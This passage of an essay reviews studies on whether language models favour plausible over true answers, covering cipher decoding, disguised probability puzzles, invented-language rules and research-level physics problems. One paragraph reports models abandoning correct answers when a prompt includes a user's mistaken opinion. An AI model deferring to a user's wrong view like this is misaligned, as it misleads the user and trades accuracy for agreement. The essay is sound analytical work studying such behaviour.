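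Hicks and colleagues could reply that rewarding correct answers doesn't make a model care about truth, any more than calibrating a thermometer makes it care about temperature. That may be so, but a thermometer can be accurate without caring about temperature. If "indifferent to truth" describes only a missing attitude, then it no longer predicts how often an assistant will be wrong.

### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

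McCoy and colleagues tested their prediction with tasks whose answers follow from a simple rule. In a shift cipher, for example, a writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. People on online forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. The method works equally well for ordinary and bizarre messages, so plausibility should make no difference.

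They prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The likely ones came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, they had RoBERTa replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words in the middle of these sentences produced the least likely set. These are some of GPT-4's results when it had to produce likely and unlikely text:

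| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, covers five models and 11 tasks. The probability of the answer had a significant effect on accuracy in all but two of the combinations of model and task that the researchers checked. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where the model got none right under any condition. The probability of the input usually had little effect.

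Familiar tasks were also easier. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages whose letters were shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts on the web, but less than 3% with any other shift. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, as in the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2. A person who can decode one shift can normally decode them all, so GPT-4 evidently wasn't applying a general method reliably. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though it too was most accurate at 13.

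An experiment by McCoy and colleagues shows how the errors arise. They changed one word in a likely sentence, encoded the result, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode it. GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when decoding "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". On sentences like this, both models produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with the noisy-channel formula, in which the best answer has the highest P(input | output) × P(output). Suppose, with invented numbers, that "changed" is 40 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence. A perfect decoder gives the coded word a probability of 1 if the original was "chanted" and 0 if it was "changed", so "chanted" scores higher however odd it is. A less reliable decoder might give 0.9 and 0.05. "Changed" then scores 0.05 × 40, or 2, which is higher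 than 0.9. If the decoder improves to 0.99 and 0.005, "chanted" scores higher again, by 0.99 to 0.2. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out these two steps, not that it really does.

The same formula shows why the experiment can't establish that a model aims at plausibility instead of truth. Most messages that people encode are ordinary sentences, so a decoder that is unsure of a letter will be right more often if it favours the ordinary reading, as a person does with bad handwriting. Even a system designed only to recover the correct message should rely on plausibility when its evidence is weak. GPT-4's fault was having weak evidence on a task where the encoded text fully determines the answer. The results are good evidence that the probability of text affects accuracy, and that the effect is large when a model hasn't mastered the task.

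These results are also weaker evidence about the cause than the paper's title suggests. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably find rare tasks harder. People may have some of the same sensitivities. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same questions about everyday causes and effects. Seemingly arbitrary changes of context and framing affected the accuracy of both, and the models tended to fail on the questions that people also found hard. That task is quite different from decoding a cipher, but the results show that sensitivity to familiar patterns is not limited to systems trained on next-word prediction.

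### Reasoning models and disguised puzzles

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether later training removes the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they gave an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages was as large as before. On all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

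The effect of task rarity shrank much more. o1 was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% accurate with the first letter, though it used far more tokens with the second. A difference in accuracy reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order.

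The improvement suggests that later training does change how a model behaves, though the remaining gap suggests that reasoning doesn't remove every trace of text prediction. OpenAI doesn't publish o1's reasoning, so the researchers could only suggest explanations for the gap. Likely text may be easier to write at each step, or o1 may be biased toward lines of reasoning that lead to likely-sounding answers. They also suggest letting a model run code. A short program can decode any shift cipher, however unlikely the message.

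Models from 2026 show a related weakness on probability puzzles. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the puzzles, with 84%. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes but kept their mathematical structure, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

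One puzzle changes the Monty Hall problem so that the contestant should keep the first door instead of switching. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another with a goat behind it. The contestant should switch, because the car is behind the remaining door two thirds of the time. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants and only the contestant can recognise. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

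If the contestant's first choice was the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the car, the host had a 50% chance of revealing the ordinary sheep. The first choice can't have been the ordinary sheep, because that is behind the open door. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the first door, and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the famous version.

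This result would be expected if models give a familiar text more weight than the details of the question. However, the set has only 20 puzzles, and Avena and colleagues chose many of them because people get them wrong too. Some of the stronger models also recognised the original puzzles behind the disguise, so it is hard to measure exactly how much disguising a puzzle lowers performance. The average also includes models answering without reasoning, most of which did worse.

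Avena and colleagues also added a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt. A bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the original score, and a wrong answer with an invented justification lowered it by 7%. A wrong answer and explanation written by another model lowered it the most, by 34%. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect against these drops. Text prediction could explain this behaviour, since writers who argue for an answer usually go on to accept it. Training on human ratings, which can favour agreement, could explain it equally well, so these errors alone can't show which part of the training history caused them.

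### Instructions that conflict with familiar patterns

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could produce extremely unlikely text when instructed to, rather than looking for failures on unlikely text. They described invented languages in ordinary English and gave no examples of the output. They were arguing against what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that superficial patterns such as which tokens occur together can explain everything a model does. They say this is a common reading of "stochastic parrot" and don't attribute it to the 2021 paper.

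One set of prompts used letter pairs that are rare in English. In a baseline, the models simply wrote a story. In a second version, the prompt listed the rare pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In a third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated whatever was in the prompt, the second and third versions should have given similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in 50 stories per version:

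| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three rows exclude text outside the story, such as comments in English. The last two models have figures only for the full output. Every model except Llama used the rare pairs far more when the pairs served a purpose. Llama's results for the second and third versions did not differ reliably.

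Another rule required the models to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that occur close together are usually related. In all five set-ups, the paired verbs were less similar under the stricter rule.

The two hardest tasks were translations between invented systems with 15 or more rules. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the endings would change the meaning. Every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. In the other task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt and gave numbers and punctuation marks new meanings. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking had a median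 score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had zero. Qwen3 with thinking occasionally produced the exact answer.

Word patterns alone do not easily explain an exact answer under so many unfamiliar rules. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large text collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. On the last task, performance fell steeply as the correct output became less like anything in ordinary text, which also supports McCoy's account.

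The results are weaker evidence about what next-word prediction achieves by itself. Llama, the only base model tested, followed the rules least well, so later training may have contributed much of the other models' success. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that their findings refute the strong hypothesis even for base models, but for Llama this depends largely on the verb task and on doing better than random strings, which is a weak test. The study's other weaknesses are that the prompts for different versions of a task differed in more than the instruction, a copying error reduced the variety of one set, and the researchers examined only outputs, not internal activity. They describe their result as proof that such behaviour exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

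The study also shows that the word "plausible" is ambiguous. A string full of "qw" and "jx" is extremely implausible as English, but it is the likely continuation of a prompt that asks for it, provided that the model's predictions reflect the instruction. The claim that a model aims at plausible text therefore doesn't imply that it favors familiar phrases, although the argument from history often persuades because people read it that way. The experiment neither supports nor weakens the charge that models are indifferent to truth, because a model can follow an arbitrary rule without being right about the world.

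### Answers that nobody had published

Research calculations are a better test of truth, because a question can have a definite answer that doesn't appear in any training text. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 such problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Most ask for a known method under new conditions, and the answer is a number or sequence that an agent can't easily guess. The agents could write and run programs, and the researchers tested them with and without web search:

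| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to an equation. No other agent solved it either. Astra at first seemed to have got several more wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one every time.

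Some of the weaker agents' mistakes look like the embers that McCoy and colleagues describe. One problem was to repeat in four dimensions a calculation that a published paper had done in five. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Opus used the starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question, a mistake it didn't make without web access. Astra solved both. Some systems evidently still follow existing text when the problem differs from it, but the best one avoided this on nearly every problem.

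If the argument from history concludes that assistants will give the expected answer even when the correct one is different, these results contradict it. They don't show that next-word prediction alone is enough, because the agents had been through extensive later training and could check their work by running code. Good scores without web search suggest that they had also memorised many formulas from the physics literature, most of which are presumably correct.

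The test also has limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. They graded only final answers, and some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, which could have leaked solutions. They also stress that a physicist has to choose worthwhile questions before calculating anything, and say that in their experience current agents are poor at this.

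Leaked solutions are even less of a worry for problems that nobody had solved, because no training text can have contained the proofs. Chandra and colleagues point to AI solutions of open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Results are more mixed on physics tests where researchers change the theory itself. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models derive published results and then work out the consequences of altered assumptions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the altered ones. The two sets contain different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they clearly varied more between models when the assumptions were altered.

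A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model might have followed steps that a physicist would accept, or used some mix of recall and trial and error. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science "far from settled" two months after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem. A proof that a program can verify is correct regardless of what the network computed to produce it.

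A defender of the argument can reply that the correct result is the most plausible continuation of a physics problem, since a competent expert would write it next. This reply keeps the premise about plausibility but gives up the contrast with truth. If plausible text includes the right answer to a problem that nobody has solved, then aiming at plausible text is no reason to expect a wrong one. The argument gives reason to expect errors only where likely text differs from the truth and the assistant has no good way to distinguish them. That is the case for a popular myth or an obscure person's birthday, unless later training has corrected the myth or a search turns up the date, but not for a calculation that the assistant can check with a program.
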